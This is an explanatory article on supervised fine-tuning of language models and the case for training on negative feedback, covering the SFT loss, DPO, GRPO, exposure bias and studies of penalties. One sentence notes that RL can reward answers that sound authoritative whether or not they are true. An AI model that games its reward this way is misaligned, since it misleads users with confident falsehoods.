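# Limitations of supervised fine-tuning: missing negative feedback, too few conflicting instructions, and persistent hallucination

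## What supervised fine-tuning is and what it is accused of

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers collect prompts, pair each one with an answer written by a person or a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce those answers. This turns a program that continues text into an assistant that responds to requests. Developers usually go on to train the model on judgments of answers. The case for this further training rests partly on three complaints about using SFT alone: that it never shows the model which answers are wrong or unsafe, that its examples seldom include conflicting instructions, and that the model still makes things up.

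### From text predictor to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts them one at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens that came before. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers produce a base model by adjusting the model's parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next, across a very large body of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) credits this phase with the bulk of what language models can do, but also describes an "objective mismatch" between the statistics of text, which the base model has learned, and what its user wants done. A 2025 University of Toronto lecture gives the example of the request "Could you do me a big favour?", which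 a base model may well continue with "Sorry, I'm too busy today." That reply is a good guess at what follows those words on the internet, but it is useless as an answer from an assistant.

SFT keeps the method of pretraining and changes the text. Each training example, called a demonstration, consists of a prompt and the answer that the model is to imitate. Training lowers a single quantity, the loss:

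loss = − Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

The sum runs over the tokens of the demonstrated answer, and p is the probability the model currently assigns to each one. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and less probable tokens add more.

Yang (2026), in the Stanford lecture *Post-training*, uses the example answer "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". Suppose the prompt asks what Avatar is, and the answer has seven tokens, one for each of its six words and one to mark the end. Suppose also that the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, which are invented numbers. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, which is 4.30. The word "fantasy" contributes 2.30 of that, so training pushes hardest to raise its probability. If the probability of "fantasy" after "Avatar is a" rises to 0.4 and the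 others stay the same, the loss falls to 2.91. SFT consists entirely of adjustments like this, repeated over thousands of demonstrations.

During this calculation, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens and generates no text of its own. The loss does not depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong tokens. Before training, the model gave words other than "fantasy" 0.9 of the probability at the fourth token. Some of that may have gone to "adventure", which is nearly right, and some to "musical", which is not. Yang points out that the loss does not distinguish between these errors. Probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of "fantasy" lowers the total for the other words, but nothing in the demonstration marks any of them as bad.

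Later stages of training work mostly on rollouts, which are answers a model generates for training prompts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. Its usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate grader. Yang reports that almost all developers of open models now use DPO. Both kinds of training can supply negative feedback, a signal that lowers the probability of a particular answer because it was marked as bad.

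### The InstructGPT pipeline and the role of SFT today

The standard sequence of these stages goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the models, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations only.

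The first step was SFT on about 13,000 prompts with answers from the contractors, and the team ran through this data 16 times. After one pass, the loss on held-out demonstrations was already rising, a sign of overfitting. But further passes still improved people's ratings of the model's answers, so a lower loss did not necessarily mean a better assistant.

Next, the contractors ranked four to nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs, which the team used to train a reward model, a smaller language model that gives an answer a numerical score. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other.

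The last stage, RL, trained the SFT model further. The model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the SFT model's parameters to raise the scores. A penalty kept the model from drifting far from its original SFT version.

Contractors preferred the finished InstructGPT to the largest SFT model, which has 175 billion parameters, in 73.4 percent of comparisons. This figure is a fair measure of the combined effect of the later training stages. It does not show which change caused the improvement, because those stages added new prompts and much more human judgment along with the negative feedback. Ouyang and colleagues report that even after these stages, InstructGPT could still make up facts and miss false premises in an instruction.

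Four years later, the stages still come in the same order. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on models that write out long solutions before they answer. It finds that developers rarely use SFT in isolation and typically use it to prepare a model for RL. SFT should therefore be judged by how well it prepares the model, and the run that scores best on its own is not necessarily the best start for RL. Several studies in the survey find that RL goes better from an early SFT checkpoint than from a fully trained one. Researchers still disagree about what SFT teaches. One study in the survey substantially improved a model's reasoning with ten examples whose content had been corrupted, which suggests that the model learned a format. Others find that SFT enlarges the set of problems that a model can solve at all.

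The term SFT has also broadened. Yu and colleagues use it to include methods that assign a negative reward to incorrect solutions, which do not fit the loss given above. The complaints concern SFT in the narrow sense, in which the model learns only by imitating good answers.

### Where the complaints come from

Two of the three complaints became prominent in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. On April 19, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, gave a public lecture at Berkeley, which the university later released on Berkeley Talks as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he argued that SFT on answers outside a model's knowledge teaches it to make answers up. He added that demonstrations can show a model how to express uncertainty or challenge a premise but don't teach it when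 to do so, and he proposed RL for that.

The same month, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote up the argument for a wider audience in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023). He had been puzzled about why learning from demonstrations would not be enough. He is unconvinced by the popular answer that a prompt has many good replies and SFT rewards only one, since SFT works well in practice. He gives more weight to an argument from learning theory that a learner who receives only positive examples is weaker than one who can also find out that a guess is wrong. He calls Schulman's argument about truthfulness the core one.

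Both points soon became standard teaching. Chaudhari and colleagues write that SFT does not penalize a model for hallucinating and does not let it learn from neutral or negative feedback. The slides of a university course, *LLM alignment pipeline* (2025), list "Doesn't learn from negative feedback" first among the limitations of instruction tuning, which is SFT on instructions and answers.

Goldberg does not mention the complaint about conflicting instructions, and it does not appear in The Decoder's account of Schulman's lecture. The support for it comes from how researchers build their data. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) examines how compliance falls as a prompt accumulates instructions, and its dataset follows sampling rules meant to exclude conflicting ones. Researchers who want conflicts have to create them. *Control Illusion* (2025) mixed about 3,000 training examples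 built from conflicting pairs of constraints with 20,000 ordinary samples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) used a program to generate 9,544 training pairs by setting 99 text-processing instructions against one another. These papers do not count the conflicts in ordinary SFT data, but their methods suggest that people who collect instructions in the usual way do not expect to find many.

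### What exactly the complaints claim

The complaint about negative feedback is that SFT has no signal that marks a particular answer as bad and lowers its probability for that reason. SFT can still teach a model to refuse. BlueDot Impact's *What is supervised fine-tuning* explains that demonstrations may include polite refusals of harmful requests. The model then learns the refusal as another good answer, without being shown the harmful answer marked as bad.

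The claim about conflicts is that *the demonstrations in ordinary SFT datasets contain too few instruction conflicts to establish a rule for resolving them.* An instruction conflict occurs when no single answer can satisfy every instruction the model has received, as when an application's developer asks for one sentence and its user asks for four. Work on InstructGPT shows how such a gap in coverage can arise. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. They also faced a related problem when a user asked for something potentially harmful, because their own standards then conflicted. They prioritized helpfulness during training, but told contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

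The complaint about hallucination, meaning a confident false statement, is that training a model to imitate true answers does not by itself stop it from producing false ones. Schulman and Goldberg make a stronger claim, that imitation can itself teach a model to make things up. An SFT model that hallucinates is enough to support the weaker claim, but the stronger one requires a comparison showing that some feature of the demonstrations increases hallucination.

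Each complaint can be read at three levels: what the SFT loss makes possible in principle, what the usual datasets lead a model to do, and how a system behaves after a full pipeline of which SFT is one part. The complaint about negative feedback concerns the loss, so better demonstrations cannot answer it. A developer can add supervision on bad outputs, which Chaudhari and colleagues call "a feasible option", but this changes the objective. The complaint about conflicting instructions concerns the datasets. The loss does not prevent developers from writing demonstrations in which instructions conflict, so a critic needs a further argument to show that SFT *cannot* teach a rule for conflicts. The complaint about hallucination concerns both the loss and the datasets, because it depends on how well the demonstrations' assertions match what the particular base model can already state correctly,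 and a demonstrator usually cannot check this.

The behavior of finished products isn't direct evidence for or against any of these claims, because other training also shapes it. A commercial chatbot may refuse dangerous requests because of its preference training. If it invents a citation, SFT is only one possible cause. Yang warns that RL can reward answers that sound authoritative whether or not they are true. In a second 2023 talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman explained that training on human feedback replaces what people really want with a series of stand-ins, and that the model's behavior can drift further from the goal with every one.

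The comments under Goldberg's note show how easily different claims about hallucination are confused. One reader objected that in the InstructGPT paper the SFT models hallucinate less than both the base models and the models further trained with RL. Another replied that the advantage over RL held only for the largest model, and by a small margin. But these measurements come from tasks such as summarization, where the prompt supplies a text and a hallucination is any information that the text does not contain. Goldberg had excluded such tasks, because his argument concerns questions that a model must answer from memory. The InstructGPT figures are evidence against the claim that SFT increases fabrication of every kind, but they do not test his narrower claim.

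## What the training signal says about answers that are not shown

When SFT raises the score of a demonstrated token, it lowers the score of every other token in the vocabulary, so it does give some negative feedback. But how much it lowers them doesn't depend on whether those tokens are wrong. The complaint that SFT gives no negative feedback is correct only in this narrower sense.

### How one demonstration moves the scores

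At each position in an answer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The SFT loss for a single demonstrated token d is −log p(d). Substituting the softmax gives

−log p(d) = −z(d) + log Σ exp(z(j))

The gradient is the rate at which this loss changes with each score. The term −z(d) contributes −1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for the others. The term with the sum contributes p(i) for every token, including the demonstrated one. The gradient is therefore p(d) − 1 for the demonstrated token and p(i) for every other token.

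Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. The demonstrated token's score rises in proportion to 1 − p(d), where p(d) is that token's current probability. Every other token's score falls in proportion to its own current probability.

Take the demonstration "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Suppose that only four tokens can follow "is", and that the model gives them the invented probabilities below. One step of size 1 on the scores has this effect:

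| Next token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.200 | +0.80 | 0.468 |
| Sydney | 0.600 | −0.60 | 0.346 |
| Melbourne | 0.150 | −0.15 | 0.136 |
| called | 0.050 | −0.05 | 0.050 |

Sydney's score falls the most, as it should, but this is because the model had given it the highest probability of the other tokens. If Australia had two capitals, Canberra and Sydney, this demonstration would produce exactly the same numbers. The word "called" could begin a correct answer, "called Canberra", but its score falls by the same rule. It falls less than Sydney's only because the model had given it less probability.

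A smaller step can raise the probability of a wrong token. A step one-tenth the size raises Canberra to 0.221, lowers Sydney to 0.577, and raises Melbourne from 0.150 to 0.151. Melbourne's probability rises although its score falls, because Sydney's score falls further and probabilities depend on relative scores.

The SFT loss lowers the scores of tokens outside the demonstrated answer, although critics of SFT sometimes overstate their case and say it does not. In *ORPO*, which proposes adding a penalty for disfavored answers to the SFT loss, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) write that the ordinary loss puts no direct penalty on these scores because it multiplies the terms for those tokens by zero. Those terms do vanish, but the scores also appear in the denominator of the softmax, and through it the loss pushes each score down in proportion to the token's probability, p(i). Their broader point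 is still correct, because the loss has no mechanism for penalizing an answer because people rejected it.

The training signal does not distinguish a wrong answer from one that merely differs from the demonstration. It gives no direct guidance on how to continue a partial answer that no demonstration contains, and it does not evaluate complete answers that the model has written itself.

### Wrong answers and merely different ones

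According to the diversity argument, as Goldberg describes it, SFT "punishes" the model for even slight departures from the prescribed text, although other answers may be just as good. The demonstrator may also insist on wording that is hard for the model to learn when it could already give an equally good answer in other words. Goldberg doubts this argument because SFT works well in practice and because RL is difficult. In RL, someone or something has to score each answer, and a single score at the end doesn't show which parts were good.

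The gradient is another reason for doubt. Suppose many people complete the sentence about Australia, 70 percent with "Canberra" and 30 percent with "called Canberra". Averaged over these demonstrations, the gradient for "called" is p − 0.3, so training lowers the probability of "called" when it is above 0.3 and raises it when it is below. Nobody writes "Sydney", so its average gradient is its own probability, and training keeps pushing that probability toward zero. With enough varied and accurate demonstrations, SFT does separate valid alternatives from errors.

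SFT distinguishes between answers by how often demonstrators give them, which is an imperfect guide to correctness. If 5 percent of demonstrators believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney, SFT trains the model to give that answer 5 percent of the time. SFT treats a correct answer that no demonstrator writes the same as a mistake. If each prompt has only one demonstration, demonstrations for similar prompts are the model's only way to learn which other answers would have been acceptable.

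Attempts to improve SFT run into the same limit. SFT pushes hardest on demonstrated tokens that the model considers unlikely. Such a token may be a crucial step in a solution or just an odd word choice. Yu and colleagues survey several methods that weight tokens by their probability or loss, and conclude that these quantities alone are a poor way to tell hard reasoning steps from noise. Another method they cover preserves the relative probabilities of the alternatives to each demonstrated token, so that a later RL stage still has different answers to explore.

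One reader of Goldberg's note asked whether a supervised loss on preferences could handle the many valid answers without RL. DPO is such a loss, but it requires someone to supply worse answers and mark them as worse.

Hong and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects answers the model is not shown. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt, and fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen answers. During training, the log probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the chosen ones. Sometimes a rejected answer was more probable than the chosen one.

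At each position in the demonstration, the gradient directly lowers the score of every token except the demonstrated one. Suppose that a chosen and a rejected answer are both 50 tokens long and first differ at the fifth token. Training lowers the score of the rejected answer's fifth token, but has no direct effect on the 45 tokens after it, because they follow a partial answer that is not in the chosen text. Their probabilities change only because the model uses the same parameters everywhere. When a model learns from the chosen answers how to reply in a conversation, the rejected answers can become more probable too, since they are also replies in a conversation. Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation: SFT guides the model toward dialogue in general, and nothing penalizes the unwanted part of it.

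The experiment is good evidence that imitating preferred answers does not by itself teach a model which answers people prefer. It is weaker evidence that SFT makes bad behavior more common. The experiment used a small model and a single dataset. A rejected answer lost a comparison but may still be acceptable. The rejected answers may also have gained probability largely from continuations that were not dialogue, which an assistant has no use for.

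### Partial answers that no demonstration contains

The 45 tokens without a direct push are a small example of a general problem. During SFT, a model continues only from the demonstrator's tokens, but when it writes an answer, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Yu and colleagues list it among the intrinsic limitations of standard SFT.

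Researchers in imitation learning, where machines learn a task by copying an expert, had a theory of this problem long before chatbots. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out that supervised learning normally assumes training and test examples come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when a learner acts, because its actions affect the situations it meets next. For example, a driving program that drifts toward the edge of the road soon encounters views that a careful human driver never recorded. Ross and Bagnell show that errors can compound in this way, and their bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length.

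*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation of the learner's worst-case expected loss. Let H be the number of steps in the task and ε the probability of a mistake at each step. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the learner never recovers and loses one point for that step and each remaining step, for a total of H − t + 1 points. Weighting these losses by their probabilities and adding them up gives an expected loss that grows roughly as εH² until it approaches its ceiling of H.

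If a model makes a mistake at one token in 1,000 and never recovers, it loses an average of 4.9 tokens in an answer of 100 tokens and 18.8 in an answer of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, it loses an average of 368, more than a third. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, the average losses at these three lengths would be only 0.1, 0.2 and 1 token.

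Nearly all of the damage in this example comes from never recovering after a mistake, which is a pessimistic assumption for language models. A model that has written "Sydney" can still add "or rather, Canberra", and one badly chosen word rarely ruins everything after it. The quadratic bound therefore describes the worst case rather than the typical behavior of a chatbot.

One remedy is to collect demonstrations in the situations the learner reaches itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduces an algorithm for this, DAgger. The learner attempts the task, an expert records what they would have done at each point, and the learner trains on these corrections. If a single bad action does no lasting damage, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the task. For a language model, the equivalent would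 be for people to continue the model's own flawed drafts. The expert never labels an action as bad. DAgger works by widening the range of situations in the training examples, so better demonstrations can solve this problem without negative feedback.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute the idea that the error of plain imitation must grow quadratically with the length of the task. Behavior cloning is imitation learning's term for supervised training on an expert's actions. Earlier analyses mostly counted the average number of wrong actions per step. Foster and colleagues analyze behavior cloning with the log loss, which SFT uses, and look at the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the task.

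Their argument is simplest for a deterministic expert, one who always does the same thing in the same situation. The learner and the expert then follow the same path until their first disagreement. The probability of a disagreement is therefore the same along the learner's path as along the expert's, where the training data come from. What the learner does after it has gone astray no longer matters for the bound, because the analysis already counts the whole task as lost. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by no more than

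8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

In this formula, n is the number of demonstrations, R is the highest total reward that the task can yield, and |Π| is the number of policies, or ways of behaving, that the learner chooses among. The length of the task does not appear. If each step can earn one point, R equals the length and the bound grows linearly with it. If a grader gives one mark for the whole answer, the bound is the same for answers of any length.

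This is compatible with the figures for the model that never recovers, because its error rate stays at one token in 1,000 as the answers get longer. In the setting of Foster and colleagues, longer demonstrations also contain more evidence about the expert. The same number of demonstrations therefore limits the probability of *any* mistake in the answer, so the error rate per token must fall as the answers grow. If that rate halves when the length goes from 100 tokens to 200, the expected loss rises from 4.9 tokens to 9.7 instead of 18.8.

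The result requires a learner that can behave exactly like the expert and uses the same parameters at every step. Language models meet the second condition but not necessarily the first. The result also assumes a deterministic expert, whereas people word the same answer in different ways. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed may again grow quadratically with the length of the task if every step earns its own reward, but still does not depend on length if the total reward has a fixed ceiling. This second finding favors SFT wherever users care about an answer as a whole.

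Foster and colleagues' experiments broadly fit the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not widen as the task got longer. In simplified tests of text generation, performance was also largely independent of length, although they call these results more nuanced. They also expect imitation from fixed demonstrations to be sometimes unstable in practice, and think existing theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why. They do not study in depth what happens when the learner cannot match the expert.

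*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) analyzes such a case. Yu and colleagues cite it for the finding that models trained only on the shortest correct paths do not learn to backtrack, or return to an earlier decision when a line of reasoning fails. The finding is a mathematical proof about a very simple model (a table of probabilities for moving from one edge of a graph to the next), not a measurement on a language model.

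The graph represents a reasoning problem. A path leads from the start to a fork, where it divides into branches that each end in a leaf, and one leaf is the target. Each branch passes through a series of stages, and at each stage several parallel edges connect the same two points. The model initially chooses at random among the available moves. SFT then trains it on shortest paths from the start to the leaves. The demonstrator always takes the branch that leads to the target, but the model's choices cannot depend on the target, so it cannot copy the demonstrator exactly and often ends up at the wrong leaf.

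SFT teaches the model to keep moving forward along a branch with near certainty, but it leaves the probabilities for moves on the way back unchanged because no demonstration contains any. Suppose a branch has three stages with five parallel edges each. To retreat past one stage, the model has to continue backward twice, with probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6. The probability that it gets past all three without turning around is (5/36)³, or about 1 in 370. If it turns around, it follows its training forward to the same dead end. The expected search time grows exponentially with the number of stages.

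Wei and Kim compare this with RL that rewards the model for reaching the target and subtracts a penalty for every step. The model trains on its own paths, including long and unsuccessful ones, and learns that when it hits a dead end it should go straight back to the fork. The expected search time grows only with the number of branches times the number of stages. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 stages and five parallel edges per stage, the search time settled at 900 steps.

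Wei and Kim prove that SFT can teach backtracking. When the original model imitates paths from the RL-trained model, including the retreats, its search time grows at the same modest rate. The exponential growth in search time also disappears if a separate program prevents the model trained on shortest paths from making the same move twice. That model fails because it keeps running into dead ends, which its demonstrations don't include.

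The table has separate parameters for every situation, so training on forward moves leaves backward moves unchanged. A language model uses the same parameters for both, so SFT on clean solutions could either improve or damage its ability to correct itself. The evidence from actual language models is mixed. Yu and colleagues cite one study suggesting that leaving erroneous steps in worked solutions may help models learn to check their work and backtrack, and another in which training on solutions with "aha moments" (sudden changes of approach in the middle of the reasoning) may have made performance worse.

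### Verdicts on the model's own answers

During SFT, the model never submits its own answers, so it gets no feedback when they are wrong. Goldberg uses an argument from learning theory to explain why this could matter. A teacher who controls which examples a learner sees can, through malice or negligence, withhold important ones and lead the learner to adopt a false rule. If the learner can propose answers and ask whether they are correct, the teacher has to reveal the mistake.

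Suppose a teacher gives Paris as the capital of France, Tokyo as the capital of Japan and Cairo as the capital of Egypt. All three examples fit the rule "name the largest city". A learner that adopts this rule will answer "Sydney" for Australia, and more examples in which the capital is also the largest city will never correct it. If the learner could ask whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, the teacher's answer would correct the mistake.

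Goldberg believes this is part of why language models need RL. He notes that whether a negligent demonstrator confuses a model in practice depends on how closely the model's training resembles the situation in the argument.

The teacher in the argument selects examples in a misleading way. If the demonstrations are instead a fair sample of the questions users ask, they will include countries like Australia. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues covers this case. When the demonstrations come from the expert's normal behavior on the task and the learner can match that behavior, the learner's distribution of answers approaches the expert's as the number of demonstrations grows, even without negative feedback.

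SFT also learns more from positive examples than a learner that only sorts statements into true and false. Correct examples of capitals never contradict someone who believes that every city is a capital. But a language model has to divide its probability among the possible answers. If it gives Canberra and Sydney half each as the capital of Australia, its loss is log 2, about 0.69, every time a demonstration has "Canberra", while a model that is certain of Canberra has no loss. Sydney's absence from the data is therefore evidence against it, as long as the data cover the question. But real datasets have systematic omissions, such as the unclear prompts that OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to skip.

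The learner in the argument can also choose its own questions. In RL, the model produces the answers, but developers usually choose the prompts. If the prompts include no country whose capital is smaller than its largest city, the false rule can survive RL as it survives SFT. Even with the right prompts, the model tests only the answers it gives. An answer with a probability of 0.60, like "Sydney" in the table, has a 99 percent chance of appearing at least once in five attempts. A mistake the model makes once in 10,000 answers has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts.

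Goldberg also explicitly assumes that the teacher, however negligent, always answers truthfully, which he considers reasonable in a theoretical framework. In practice, the teacher is whoever or whatever grades the answers, and any grader can be wrong. A grader who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will reinforce that mistake when the question should have exposed it.

Even a truthful verdict can be less informative than a demonstration. Learning that "Sydney" is wrong leaves every other candidate open, whereas a demonstration supplies "Canberra". If the model in the table ruled out Sydney and kept the other three tokens in proportion, Canberra would rise only to 0.50, and Melbourne would rise to 0.375. A verdict has the advantage of addressing a mistake this particular model has made, which a demonstrator working in advance cannot see. But a demonstrator who read the model's answers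 first could target the same mistake by writing out the correct answer. Goldberg's argument therefore strongly supports training a model on its own outputs, but gives weaker support to the view that the feedback must be negative.

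## What changes when wrong answers enter training

RL usually makes two separate changes to SFT at once. It trains the model on its own outputs, and it penalizes the bad ones. Either change could explain RL's advantage over SFT. So could the amount of data, because an RL run usually exposes a model to many more answers than an SFT dataset contains.

### Ways of penalizing an answer

The simplest penalty reverses the sign of the SFT loss, so training minimizes log p for a bad answer instead of −log p for a good one, where p is the probability the model assigns to the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that this objective has no lower limit and doesn't specify a replacement for the bad answer. Log p keeps falling as p approaches zero, so training can keep lowering the answer's probability long after the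 model has stopped giving it. Developers use such penalties to make models forget private or harmful text. One method for this, negative preference optimization, weakens the penalty on an answer once its probability has dropped well below its starting value.

DPO sets the bad answer against a better one. Its loss for a pair is

−log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Here Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the changes in the log probability of the better and the worse answer since DPO began, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each step pushes the better answer up and the worse one down with equal weight, and the weight shrinks as the gap Δ₊ − Δ₋ grows. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can decrease even when both answers become less likely, for example if the log probability of the better answer falls by 1 and that of the worse one by 5.

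In RL, an answer can count as bad because it scores below average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, has the model write several rollouts for each prompt. On a mathematics problem, a program typically gives a rollout 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then subtracts the mean score of the prompt's rollouts from each score.

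Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. SFT on the correct ones ignores the other six. GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, subtracts the mean reward of 0.25, so each correct rollout gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, giving about +1.73 and −0.58.) If only one of the eight were wrong, it would get −0.875 and the others +0.125 each. If all eight were wrong, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt, so GRPO penalizes a wrong answer only when the model has also produced a better one.

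### Filtered SFT as reinforcement learning

The basic RL update multiplies each rollout's score by the gradient of its log probability and sums the results. If correct rollouts score 1, wrong ones score 0, and no baseline is subtracted, the six wrong rollouts contribute nothing and the two correct ones contribute the same gradients as in SFT. SFT on a model's own filtered answers is therefore a form of RL without explicit penalties.

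The match is exact only for a single step on fresh rollouts. A developer who filters once and then trains for several passes is training on answers from an older version of the model. Many developers also keep just one correct answer per prompt, so a problem the model solves once in 100 attempts counts as much as one it always solves. In RL, the problem it always solves would supply far more correct rollouts.

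The example of Australia's capital shows what the subtraction changes. The model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.20, "Sydney" 0.60, "Melbourne" 0.15 and "called" 0.05. Suppose the first token settles the rest of the answer and "called" always leads to "called Canberra", so a quarter of the model's answers are correct. Suppose also that eight rollouts contain Canberra twice, Sydney five times and Melbourne once. One step of size 1, averaged over the eight rollouts, changes the scores as follows. In the negative-only column, each wrong rollout scores −1 and training ignores the correct ones.

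| First token | Times drawn | Filtered SFT | Negative only | Group mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | +0.200 | +0.150 | +0.188 |
| Sydney | 5 | −0.150 | −0.175 | −0.156 |
| Melbourne | 1 | −0.038 | −0.013 | −0.031 |
| called | 0 | −0.013 | +0.038 | 0 |

The methods move scores in different directions only for "called", the correct answer that was never sampled. Filtered SFT lowers its score, negative-only training raises it, and subtracting the mean leaves it unchanged.

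This disagreement is due to chance. On average, "called" appears 0.4 times in eight rollouts. Over many sets of eight from the same model, filtered SFT and negative-only training change the four scores by the same amounts on average: +0.150, −0.150, −0.038 and +0.038. Subtracting the group mean gives seven-eighths of these amounts. The probabilities of correct and wrong answers add up to one, so raising the first is the same as lowering the second. With unlimited fresh rollouts, penalties would add no information beyond what the model gets from rewards for its own correct answers. Any benefit from penalties must come from practical training conditions, where the model draws a few answers per prompt and often takes several training steps before drawing new ones.

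Wu and colleagues (2026) also interpret ordinary SFT, where someone else writes the demonstrations, as RL with an implicit reward. To get the same average update from the model's own rollouts, a grader would have to give the demonstrated answer a reward of 1/p, where p is the model's probability of producing it, and every other answer 0. "Canberra" has a p of 0.20, so its reward is 5. The average reward is always 1, and subtracting it leaves +4 for "Canberra" and −1 for everything else. Multiplying these rewards by the four probabilities gives +0.80, −0.60, −0.15 and −0.05, the same changes in score that SFT on a single demonstration of "Canberra" produces.

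This reading explains why a few strange demonstrations can dominate training. The implicit reward is 1/p, so at a probability of 0.01 it is 100. Multiplying each token's loss by its probability cancels the factor 1/p, which gives a rationale for some of the weighted losses that Yu and colleagues survey. However, it also weakens the push toward unexpected but crucial tokens.

### Where the lost probability goes

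Lowering the probability of one answer must raise the probability of others. According to Wang and colleagues, Ren and Sutherland (2025) analyzed a single penalty step and found that the probability moves to the alternatives the model already favors, an effect known as squeezing.

Suppose a preference dataset marks "Melbourne" as a bad answer in the example. A step that reverses the SFT gradient lowers Melbourne's score by 0.85 and raises each other score in proportion to that token's probability. Melbourne's probability falls from 0.15 to 0.04, as intended. But the probability of Sydney, the main wrong answer, rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and the probability of Canberra, the correct answer, falls from 0.20 to 0.17.

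Penalizing "Sydney" works much better. Its probability drops from 0.60 to 0.46, while Canberra's rises to 0.28 and Melbourne's to 0.20. This case is more typical in RL, because the wrong answers a model writes most often are also penalized most often. Five of the six wrong rollouts in the table are "Sydney". A fixed set of preference pairs doesn't guarantee this, because its rejected answers may come from other models and may be ones the model in training rarely writes.

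Squeezing describes a single training step, but a full run combines many steps with rewards for good answers. Wang and colleagues tested whether penalties keep steering a model in a consistent direction. They collected the final model's answers to held-out prompts. Then they compared gradients at earlier checkpoints of the same run to see whether the reward and penalty parts of the objective were each moving the model toward or away from those answers.

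In DPO, the result depended on the prompts. On prompts like those in training, the reward part determined the direction of the model's changes, and the penalties had no clear effect. On related prompts from a different dataset, the reward part determined the direction at first while the penalties pushed in the opposite direction, and later the two swapped roles. This happened with both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Removing whichever part was the opposing one made the finished model worse.

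In PPO and GRPO, the reward part moved the model toward its final answers throughout, and the penalties moved it away by a similar amount, so the roles did not swap. Wang and colleagues interpret this as keeping the model open to other answers. That is plausible, but the method cannot show that the penalties led the model to anything better, because it measures movement toward the model's final answers, whether or not they are correct. Adjusting the penalties' strength during training provides more direct evidence. It improved results in every setting the team reports, and DPO gained from gradually shifting weight from rewards to penalties.

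### Training on only right or only wrong rollouts

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested positive and negative feedback separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem in each batch. One version of the training used only the correct rollouts and raised their probability, much like filtered SFT with constantly renewed data. Another used only the wrong rollouts and lowered their probability. They compared both versions with PPO and GRPO, which use correct and wrong rollouts together.

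The main measure was Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Varied attempts raise the score more as k grows. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50 percent at every k, while a model with a 30 percent chance on every problem scores 30 percent at k = 1 and 94 percent at k = 8.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, only on correct rollouts improved Pass@1 but lowered Pass@k for k above 8. Training it only on wrong rollouts improved Pass@k over almost the whole range of k. Without reinforcing a correct answer, this method came close to PPO and GRPO at k = 1 and generally beat them at k = 256.

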